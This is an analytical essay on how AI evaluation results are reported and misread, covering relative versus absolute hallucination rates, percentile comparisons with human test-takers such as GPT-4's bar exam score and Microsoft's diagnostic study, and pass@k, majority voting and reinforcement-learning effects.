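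In The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, a commentator wrote that GPT-5's hallucination rate was 26% smaller than GPT-4o's, "11.6% vs 20.6%". The 26% is the relative reduction per claim, but the two quoted rates are per response. The per-response rate fell by 44%, so the mistake understated the improvement.

The chart also shows that GPT-5's responses contained fewer correct claims on average than GPT-4o's, 5.9 against 6.8. A response with fewer claims has fewer chances to include an error, so GPT-5's responses may be faulty less often partly because they contain fewer claims.

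OpenAI took the prompts for this test from real ChatGPT conversations, chosen to be representative, and let the models search the web. An AI model, also with web access, graded the responses. OpenAI found that it agreed with human graders on 75% of claims. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff thought that the AI had usually caught more errors than the humans. Even so, when two graders disagree on one claim in four, a rate of 4.5% is less precise than its decimal suggests. If the AI raises false alarms at a similar rate for both models, these make the relative improvement look smaller than it is, as a faulty answer key would. Errors that it misses could distort the comparison in either direction.

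Other tests of the same models gave different reductions. On LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, OpenAI reported more than five times fewer errors for GPT-5 thinking than for o3. Weights & Biases gives the error rates for one part of LongFact as 4.5% for o3 and 0.7% for GPT-5, so the share of correct claims rose from 95.5% to 99.3%. In OpenAI's tests, o3 graded its own answers as well as GPT-5's. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers without web access was 46% for o3 and 40% for GPT-5 thinking, a relative reduction of only 13%.

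Outside OpenAI, TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reported hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o on a public leaderboard, a reduction of 6%. Human Progress carried an article in which a researcher named Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access got half as many citations wrong as GPT-4o. The error rate did halve, but GPT-5 still got 39% of citations wrong, which is too many for a reliable bibliography.

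Wrong answers can fall without right answers rising, because a model can decline to answer. In OpenAI's example from SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and almost never declined. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. A headline could say that wrong answers fell by 65%, or that accuracy fell by two percentage points. A user who would act on a false answer should prefer the newer model. If the error rate counts every response that isn't correct, as it does on most leaderboards, the newer model is slightly worse, at 78% against 76%.

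### The 2026 launches

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that individual claims by GPT-5.4 were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, and that its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. The sentence reporting these figures gives no starting rates. An 18% reduction would be nine percentage points if half of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, but less than two if a tenth did.

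The prompts had also changed. OpenAI said in its announcement that it tested GPT-5.4 on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Fortune (2026) reported the 33% and 18% figures without mentioning this, so readers may assume they describe everyday use.

Flagged conversations are a reasonable place to look for improvement because they contain errors that bothered people, but they may also favor the newer model. If two models are equally reliable but tend to fail on different questions, a test made of questions the older model got wrong will make the newer one look better. How much this affected OpenAI's result depends on which models produced the flagged answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes them only as "prior models", and says that the set captures especially error-prone cases and does not represent ordinary traffic.

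OpenAI reported that individual claims by GPT-5.5, released in April, were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's in the same kind of test. Taken literally, this means GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right, because a 23% relative gain from any higher rate would exceed 100%. OpenAI may have meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is how it had worded the previous result. If 10% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, the share of correct claims would then have risen from 90% to 92.3%.

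GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains the gap by saying that the new model makes more claims per response, which is arithmetically plausible. If a response makes ten independent claims and 5% of claims are false, about 40% of responses contain an error. If the share of false claims then falls by 23% but the number of claims per response rises to between 12 and 13, about 39% of responses still contain an error. The reader gets more correct information but has to check nearly as many responses as before. A launch post would need both figures to show that the model had become more accurate per claim and that its responses contained errors nearly as often.

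The choice of predecessor can also change the size of a reduction. According to figures that AIgazine, a minor outlet, attributed to the GPT-5.2 system card, 0.8% of claims from GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect, against 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The new model's error rate was therefore 47% lower than GPT-5.1's but only 27% lower than GPT-5's, because GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. If the report is accurate, the 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking is also well below the 4.5% that OpenAI published for the same model in August 2025, presumably because OpenAI had changed the prompts or the grading. Absolute rates from different system cards may therefore be no more comparable than relative ones.

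In May, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. FeedBagel's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reported that this figure came from "high-stakes prompts" about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The reduction was 37.3% on conversations that users had flagged, but the article's headline used the larger figure.

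### How readers take relative figures

Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because a drug that cuts a patient's risk from 2% to 1% can be marketed as halving it. In a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies, Akl and colleagues compared how people responded to the same benefit in different formats. People found a treatment more persuasive when they saw the relative reduction in risk rather than the absolute one, by 0.66 standard deviations. If the responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who saw the absolute figure. People also perceived the relative reduction as larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, but showed little or no difference in how well they understood the two formats.

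The direction of this effect probably carries over to AI. "80% fewer errors", like "80% fewer heart attacks", omits the baseline, so the reader has to supply it. The size of the effect is harder to transfer. The studies covered health professionals and the public but no policymakers, and they concerned treatments, where a patient usually faces a risk once. A company may send a model a million requests a month, so cutting the error rate by one percentage point would prevent 10,000 mistakes a month, and a manager who dismissed that gain as trivial would be wrong. Buyers of AI can also try the product before they rely on it, which may correct a false impression that a patient would keep.

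The result on understanding is a reason not to simply replace relative figures with absolute ones. A reader who sees only "98% to 99%" may miss that a long automated task has become twice as feasible.

### What a fair report includes

At minimum, a developer should give the error rates before and after, from the same test, and can add the relative change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes all three figures for responses that break the company's rules on sexual content, which OpenAI expected to increase "by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%". The 40% alone would sound alarming, and a hurried reader might see no difference between the two rates if they appeared alone. With all three figures, readers can see that the expected increase is noticeable and amounts to two more such responses in every 10,000.

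Published rates should also state the unit (claims, responses or whole tasks), what counts as an error, and how the testers chose the prompts. Readers need to know who or what graded the answers, how often the grader was wrong, and how many questions the model declined. For GPT-5, most of this fits in two sentences: "On typical ChatGPT conversations with web search, 4.8% of GPT-5's responses in thinking mode contained a major factual error, compared with 22.0% for o3. An AI model did the grading, and it agreed with human graders on 75% of claims."

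When a developer publishes only the relative reduction in the error rate, readers can still set an upper limit on the improvement in percentage points. A 33% reduction cannot exceed 33 points, and it is less than 3.3 points if the old model was wrong less than 10% of the time.

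## Ranking models against human test-takers

An error rate does not show whether a person would have done better, so developers often report how a model ranks against people. Readers can understand "better than 90% of candidates" without knowing anything about the test, which also makes the claim easy to misread. The figure depends on the model's score and on who the candidates were, how widely their scores varied and what help they could use.

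### How percentiles stretch and shrink

On many exams, scores roughly follow a normal curve, with most people near the average and few far from it. The standard deviation measures the spread, and about two thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. A model that improves from the average score to half a standard deviation above it moves from the 50th percentile to the 69th. If it starts one and a half standard deviations above the average, the same improvement moves it only from the 93rd percentile to the 98th, because fewer people are left to overtake.

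Percentiles make progress look fast while a model passes through the middle of a group and slow once it nears the top. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a programming contest website that gives its users chess-style ratings, show both effects. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a rating of 1258 for o1-preview and 1673 for o1, a gain of 415 points that raised the percentile from the 62nd to the 89th. Between o1-ioi, a version of o1 specialized for contests, and o3, the rating rose by 510 points, from 2214 to 2724, but the percentile rose only from the 98th to the 99.8th.

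### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the test, reported that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent", above an average of 68, and placed in the 90th percentile. The 75 and 68 come from the multiple-choice part alone. A nearly identical release from Bucerius Law School in Germany put the model in the top 15% instead.

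The exam has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks, and each part is worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice part and 140 on the written part, which Martínez calls the essays, for a total of 298. Most states that use this exam require 270 or less to pass.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the 90th-percentile figure. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it took its percentiles from official score distributions, but none of the sources it lists covers the bar exam, and the exam's organizers do not publish percentiles. The researchers who ran the test had written in a footnote to their draft paper that GPT-4's score was "approaching the 90th percentile" on a chart from a recent exam. The chart that fits is from Illinois in February 2019, where a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

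States hold the bar exam in February and July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters do much worse than first-timers. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median score on the February 2019 chart was about 264, just below the 266 that Illinois requires, while the median July score was about 282.

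Martínez compared the same GPT-4 scores with three other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July row comes from an Illinois chart, but Martínez had to estimate the last two rows because nobody publishes those distributions. The estimates assume that scores follow a normal curve. The official average for first-timers on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. Examiners scale the essays to have about the same average, so Martínez took 287.6 as the average for the whole exam. To find the standard deviation σ, Martínez used New York's pass mark *x* and pass rate:

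σ = (*x* − μ) / *z*,

where μ is the average and *z* is the point on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the average, that has the share of failing candidates below it. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4 was therefore only 0.3 standard deviations above the average first-timer, which is the 62nd percentile.

For the last row, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. Of every 100 first-timers, about 62 score below GPT-4, and 31 of those score below 270. Removing those 31 leaves 69 who passed, of whom 31, or 45%, did worse than GPT-4. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, the value in its conversion table for a score of 300. The abstract of the working paper, Martínez (2023), also gives the 48th, so the figure may be left over from an earlier calculation.

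The percentiles for the separate parts are less certain. For each part, Martínez estimated the percentiles among people who passed by removing everyone who scored below 135 on it, although a candidate can make up for weak essays with good multiple-choice answers. Martínez admits that this assumption is implausible but expects the errors on the two parts to offset each other.

The essay score is also open to doubt. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the original study, reports that two of its authors, a law professor and an attorney, graded the essays. They tried to grade conservatively, and colleagues who checked samples gave equal or higher marks. But they did not have the official graders' training, and they compared GPT-4's answers with published "good" answers whose own marks are unknown. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the parts of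 each question one at a time, which made its answers more detailed. Martínez estimates that if the essays deserved nine points fewer out of 200, GPT-4's essay percentile among July candidates would drop from the 48th to the 31st. The drop is so large because many candidates score near the middle.

Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th-percentile figure when Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reported the dispute. They called the figure conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the objection that most February candidates had already failed the exam once. The July chart that Martínez used is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic.

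The main result holds after the correction. GPT-4 passed with 28 points to spare in most states, and the essay grades would have to be very wrong to change that. The new estimates also lower its predecessor, GPT-3.5, from OpenAI's figure of about the 10th percentile to about the 2nd among first-time test-takers. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is then 60 percentile points instead of 80, which is still very large.

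Ranking GPT-4 against any of the four groups does not show how good it was at legal work. Candidates who are sure to pass have little reason to aim for a higher score, since employers and licensing boards mostly care about whether they passed. Martínez also points out that lawyers do not answer multiple-choice questions in their work. The essays are closer to that work, and GPT-4 ranked much lower on them.

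### Contest ratings and medals

Contests have an advantage over professional exams, because people enter them to score as high as they can. But who enters varies a great deal. Codeforces is open to anyone, including beginners and casual competitors. The International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students, admits up to four contestants per country, chosen through national competitions. OpenAI's o1-ioi was at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but only at the 49th among contestants at the 2024 olympiad, under the usual limit of 50 submissions per problem. The problems also differed, so the difference in entrants may not explain the whole gap. Still, a writer could fairly have described the same model as "better than 98% of competitive programmers" or as "about average at an olympiad for teenagers".

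A medal also depends on the other contestants. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, about half of the students get a medal, and the rules aim for one gold to every two silvers and three bronzes. Gold therefore goes to roughly one contestant in twelve, and the score needed for it changes from year to year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system scored 28 out of 42, which earned a silver, one point short of gold. In 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, exactly the threshold for gold that year. The newer models had solved five of the six problems, one more than the 2024 system.

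The students were a demanding comparison group because they had trained for years and were working in their own specialty. They had two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system took up to three days on some problems, but in 2025 the models kept to the students' time limit. A headline that mentions only the medals leaves out the improvement in speed, which may matter more to a user than the extra problem solved.

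### Outscoring experts in their own field

The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, many with images. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), who designed it, reported that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The virologists averaged 22.1%, and o3 scored 43.8%.

This comparison avoids the main fault in the bar exam case. The experts answered questions chosen to match their own areas of virology and could use the internet. A broader reference group, such as all biologists, would have made o3 look even better.

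However, the sample included only about three dozen experts, so 94% means all but two of them, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to 98%. Each expert also answered only part of the test, so luck made their scores vary more than their abilities did. This probably made o3's percentile too low, since a few experts could beat it by luck.

The percentile is also a poor measure of how far anyone can rely on the model. On this test, o3 outscored nearly every expert but still got more than half of the questions wrong. The questions were meant to be hard even for specialists, so a high rank can go with a low score.

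### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Microsoft has compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians under several conditions, so readers can see how much the conditions matter. The system has a language model play a panel of five doctors, whose tasks include proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) tests physicians and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate model has the full case file and reveals only what is requested. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

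In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) announced that the system had a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The system got 80% of the cases right, or 85.5% in its most accurate version, while the 21 physicians averaged 19.9%.

The physicians had a median of 12 years in practice, but 17 worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists, so they might ordinarily have referred such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues also barred them from using search engines, AI models or other online sources, because the journal's cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The physicians were asked to complete as many cases as they could, and spent about 12 minutes on each.

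Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the physicians had to work without the textbooks, colleagues and other resources that modern medicine depends on. They also considered 21 generalists too few for broad conclusions. The sample is too small to represent the profession, but bad luck in recruiting can hardly explain the gap, since the best of the 21 got only 41% right. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the published AI scores cover all 304. The AI tended to do better on the recent cases, so this difference did not favor it.

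Microsoft's follow-up study, published in *Science* in October 2026, gave some physicians textbooks and internet search. It also added more typical cases from emergency departments. The last three rows of this table come from results reported in iNews24's *"Better than doctors"* (2026), a Korean news article.

| Comparison | AI | Physicians | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, no references (2025) | 80–85.5% | 19.9% | 4.0–4.3 | 60–66 points |
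| Journal cases, no references (2026) | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 61 points |
| Journal cases, with references (2026) | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 47 points |
| Emergency cases (2026) | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 33 points |

On the journal cases in 2026, the AI scored 83% in both rows. References raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which alone cut the ratio of the AI's score to theirs from 3.8 to 2.3. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was "more than twice as accurate" as general physicians, while iNews24 led with "up to 3.7 times". Both figures are correct, but they describe different conditions. iNews24 explains further down that the 3.7 compares the AI with doctors who had no reference materials, so only readers who stop at the opening will miss this.

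The ratio also shrinks because a higher physician score limits how large it can be. A perfect system would be 4.5 times as accurate as physicians who get 22% right, but only 2.1 times as accurate as those who get 47% right. The fall from 3.8 to 1.7 therefore exaggerates how much the AI's advantage declines on emergency cases. The difference in percentage points is a better guide. It falls by nearly half, from 61 to 33, but correctly diagnosing 33 more patients in every 100 would still be a large improvement.

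Some of the unfairness remained in 2026. According to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site that drew on TechCrunch's report, the physicians worked individually, without the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. Microsoft's researchers had asked in the preprint whether the right comparison is a single physician or a whole hospital team. They argued that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases. That explains the low human scores, but it also means that a lone generalist is easy to outscore.

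The 2025 study also could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a serious disease in a healthy person, because all the patients in the journal cases were ill, most of them with something unusual. Better conditions for the physicians would not fix this. A system that diagnoses rare diseases too readily would do well on such a test and badly in a family practice.

Results from other studies suggest that large ratios are not typical of emergency medicine. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported on a study in which an OpenAI model was correct or nearly correct in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%. The ratio is only 1.2. However, the study's cases, model and definition of a correct answer all differ from Microsoft's.

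### The case for comparing models with people

Despite these problems, human scores are useful because an AI system's score means little to a reader who does not know how hard the test is. A reader who learns only that a system diagnosed 80% of cases might think that it misses too many. The physicians' score of 20% shows that the cases were extremely hard, even if it does not show how good physicians are at their jobs.

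Many decisions also involve choosing between a model and the people available. A hospital with a full team of specialists learns little from a comparison with a lone generalist, but a remote clinic may have one generalist and nobody to call. Microsoft's comparison is close to the right one for that clinic, and its main flaw there is that the doctors weren't allowed to use references. A comparison with the best specialists would understate how much the system could help the clinic's patients.

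The choice of human comparison group does not always determine whether the AI comes out ahead. In Microsoft's studies, the AI was ahead in every comparison, including the one with references and the one with ordinary emergency cases. But on the bar exam, GPT-4 scored far above the middle of one group and slightly below the middle of another. If a claim holds against several reasonable groups, readers can be fairly confident in it without agreeing on which group is best.

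### Standards for human baselines

Researchers call the human results in such a comparison a human baseline. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 of them in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support many claims of superhuman performance. They recommend that testers decide which population to compare a model with, then recruit people who represent it. They also recommend giving people and models the same questions and comparable instructions, and reporting how participants were recruited, trained and paid, along with the uncertainty in both human and model scores.

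Hiring experts costs more than running a model many times, so a human baseline may come from only a few people. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which AI models diagnose simulated patients, has a baseline from three physicians. They scored 54%, with a margin of 28.5 points either way. The best model scored 62.1% and GPT-4 scored 51.6%, so a chart of the averages puts the physicians between them. With that margin, the physicians could be well ahead of both models or well behind.

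Testing more people narrows the margin of error, but the percentile will still mislead if they come from the wrong group. A thousand February bar exam candidates would have given a very precise percentile for GPT-4 and the same false impression. Testers can avoid this by publishing the human scores, or at least their distribution, so that others can work out the percentile for a different group. Because those data were missing, Martínez had to estimate the percentile using a normal curve and a pass rate from New York.

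The standard of "comparable conditions" is hard to apply to people and models. A physician without a textbook and a model without internet access are under the same rule, but the model has already learned from a huge amount of text, and Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect took a closed-book exam with the book open. Allowing people their usual references seems fairer for predicting performance at work. A ban makes sense if the aim is to find out what physicians know by heart, but then the headline should mention it.

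For decisions about patients, the best comparison may be between physicians with and without the system. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, according to iNews24. Unlike the journal cases, the study will include people with common complaints, and the physicians will be able to consult colleagues.

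## Counting success in any of several attempts

Human experts usually answer each test question once. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times, and its score then depends on how the tester uses the extra answers. A weak model can look strong if the tester requires only one right answer in a hundred, and requiring all hundred to be right can make a strong model look weak.

### Estimating pass@k

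The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They wrote 164 short programming problems, each with several unit tests, which automatically check a program's output. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and needed only one to succeed.

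If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@k is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The tester does not know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Making exactly *k* attempts gives only a yes or a no for each task, so the results vary a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead made *n* attempts at each task (they used 200) and counted the successes, *c*. They then worked out how often a random selection of *k* of those attempts would include a success. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of these selections contain only failures. The estimate is therefore

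1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task and two succeed. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 ways to choose five of the eight failures. The estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula for a known *p* is simpler and gives 67%, but this method gives too low a figure on average. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes only two attempts. Both attempts fail a quarter of the time, exactly one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The simple method gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these three cases, which average to 62.5%. Chen and colleagues' formula gives 0%, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75%. Their formula is right on average for any task because each selection of *k* independent attempts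 has a (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of containing only failures.

The best temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, also depends on k. For one of Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for 100 attempts, because varied answers are more likely to include a right one. A developer who chooses the temperature for pass@100 and takes pass@1 from the same runs will understate how well the model does on one attempt.

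### Same average, different models

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks, so it depends on how the model's success rate varies from task to task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) illustrates this with a two-problem dataset. The three hypothetical models in this table all have a single-attempt score of 20%. The last column gives pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for k = 5.

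| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every task | 20% | 67% | 0.03% |
| 40% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 46% | 0.5% |
| 100% on a fifth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model that solves every task 20% of the time has the highest pass@5 and the lowest pass^5. It is the best of the three for someone who can check the answers and keep a correct one, and the worst for someone who needs the model to succeed at the same task every time. The single-attempt score does not distinguish between the models.

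Even a good model scores much higher when one success in several attempts is enough than when every attempt must succeed. If a model solves a task 80% of the time, at least one of eight attempts will almost certainly succeed, but all eight will succeed only 17% of the time.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Chen and colleagues give three example problems that Codex solved with probabilities of 90%, 17% and 0.5% per attempt. With 100 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the two easier ones and have a 39% chance of solving the hardest. Its average success rate on the three would rise from 36% to 80%.

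OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of reverse-engineering tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, which suggests a similar mixture. If Astra had an 88% chance on every task, it would have failed only 0.02% of them within four attempts. It actually failed 0.8%, so a few of the tasks are probably much harder for it than the rest.

One model's lead over another can also grow or shrink with k, the number of attempts. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) compared its own training method with a standard one on several small models. On the mathematics benchmark LiveMathBench, its method's lead with Qwen2.5-3B grew from 4.1 points with one attempt to 11.9 with four, while its lead with Gemma-3-4B shrank from 1.9 points to 1.2. The paper reports results for one, two and four attempts, but a developer who picked k after seeing the results could make either lead look larger.

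### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, a model can solve a task by guessing. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 25% chance of being right on each attempt and a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on a method of training models to reason, leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason.

Questions with numerical answers can have the same problem. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) gave a small model a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model answered every problem correctly at least once. The researchers attribute this to chance, and note that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any task on which the success rate is above zero.

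*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k, the number of attempts, between 2 and 32. That range doesn't help when a question has only four possible answers, though it does when there are many. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (Le, Hua and Chawla, 2026) reports pass@8 on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, whose science questions normally come with four options. If the models saw those options, random guessing would give a pass@8 of 90%.

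### Choosing one answer from many

Someone who uses a model that is right once in 100 attempts has to find the right answer among 99 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues compare pass@k to having an oracle that knows the unit tests in advance and picks the best attempt. In their experiments, Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training, solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the unit tests to pick from 100 attempts. When they instead picked the attempt with the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Choosing by probability gained 6.8 of a possible 39.8 percentage points, or about a sixth.

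This is an example of best-of-n selection, in which a model produces n answers, a scoring method ranks them, and the system submits the top one. With a perfect scoring method, the success rate equals pass@n. A useless method does no better than a single attempt, and one that tends to prefer wrong answers can do worse. When Chen and colleagues ranked programs by total probability instead of the average per token, the results were sometimes slightly worse than picking at random.

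Majority voting, also known as cons@k, needs no scoring method. The system samples k answers and submits the most frequent one. Suppose a model gives only two answers to a question, and gives the right one 60% of the time. Voting is then right 65% of the time with three votes, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting is right 35%, 15% and 2% of the time with the same numbers of votes.

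When there are more than two possible answers, the right one wins the vote if it is more common than any other, even without a majority. As the number of votes grows, the score on a benchmark approaches the share of questions for which the right answer is the model's most common one. Voting therefore helps when a model's mistakes are scattered over many wrong answers, and hurts when the model keeps making the same mistake. It suits questions with short answers, because two correct programs or essays are rarely identical.

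Some well-known launch results have depended on such methods, among them Google's 32-sample score for Gemini Ultra and xAI's 64-vote score for Grok 3.

### The Grok 3 dispute

xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published in February of that year, announced a new model from Elon Musk's AI company. It included a chart of results on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition with 30 problems. According to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3* (2025), the chart put Grok 3 and the smaller Grok 3 mini above o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's strongest available model. xAI had used 64 votes per problem for its own models. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out o3-mini-high's score under the same method.

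Data Phoenix's *the recently launched grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* compared the figures.

| Model | One attempt | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not on the chart |

With one attempt per problem, o3-mini-high scored higher than Grok 3 mini, which scored higher than Grok 3. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and about 9 to Grok 3 mini's. The gain from voting depends on how scattered a model's mistakes are, so nobody can infer o3-mini-high's missing score with voting from the other two models' scores. If voting had added 9 points to its score too, it would have led with about 95%.

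The single-attempt comparison also has weaknesses. The figure for o3-mini-high came from MathArena, a separate leaderboard, while xAI tested the Grok models itself. With only 30 problems, a gap of several points could also be due to which problems were chosen.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice. xAI had also given the single-attempt scores elsewhere in its announcement. These are reasonable answers to a charge of deceit, but the chart was still misleading because it compared 64 answers per problem with one, and the difference was large enough to change the order of the models.

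A voting score would fairly describe a product that takes the votes before it replies. xAI's later Grok 4 Heavy is closer to this, because several agents work on each question. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that Heavy scored 44.4% on that exam, compared with 38.6% for the ordinary Grok 4 with tools. A Heavy user gets a single reply, so 44.4% is in effect a single-attempt score for a more expensive system.

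### What training adds

Researchers also use pass@k to study what models gain from training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

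They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as k grew to the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

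Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@128. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@128 is practically 100%. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@128 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied makes models more reliable without giving them new reasoning ability. To check that the original models were not just guessing, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model could solve. The original model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Guessing can hardly explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass all its unit tests by luck.

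Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found the trained model ahead at every k up to 1,024. However, they used a small language model to judge the reasoning, and although they checked its reliability by hand, any systematic mistakes could favor one style of solution. Yue and colleagues had people read the reasoning, but for only a few dozen problems, so neither study establishes how many of the original models' successes were lucky.

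Dragoi and colleagues avoid judging the reasoning and ask how often a model is right. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts, τ. They show that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights

*k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1).

At k = 1, all values of τ have equal weight. At k = 128, values below about 0.5% have half the total weight, so pass@128 mostly reflects whether a model ever solves a problem.

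On mathematics problems of a different kind from those used in training, the original model solved 14.9% of them in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four fifths. After a standard form of reinforcement learning, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The trained model was much more dependable, although the original sometimes solved more problems when given a huge number of attempts.

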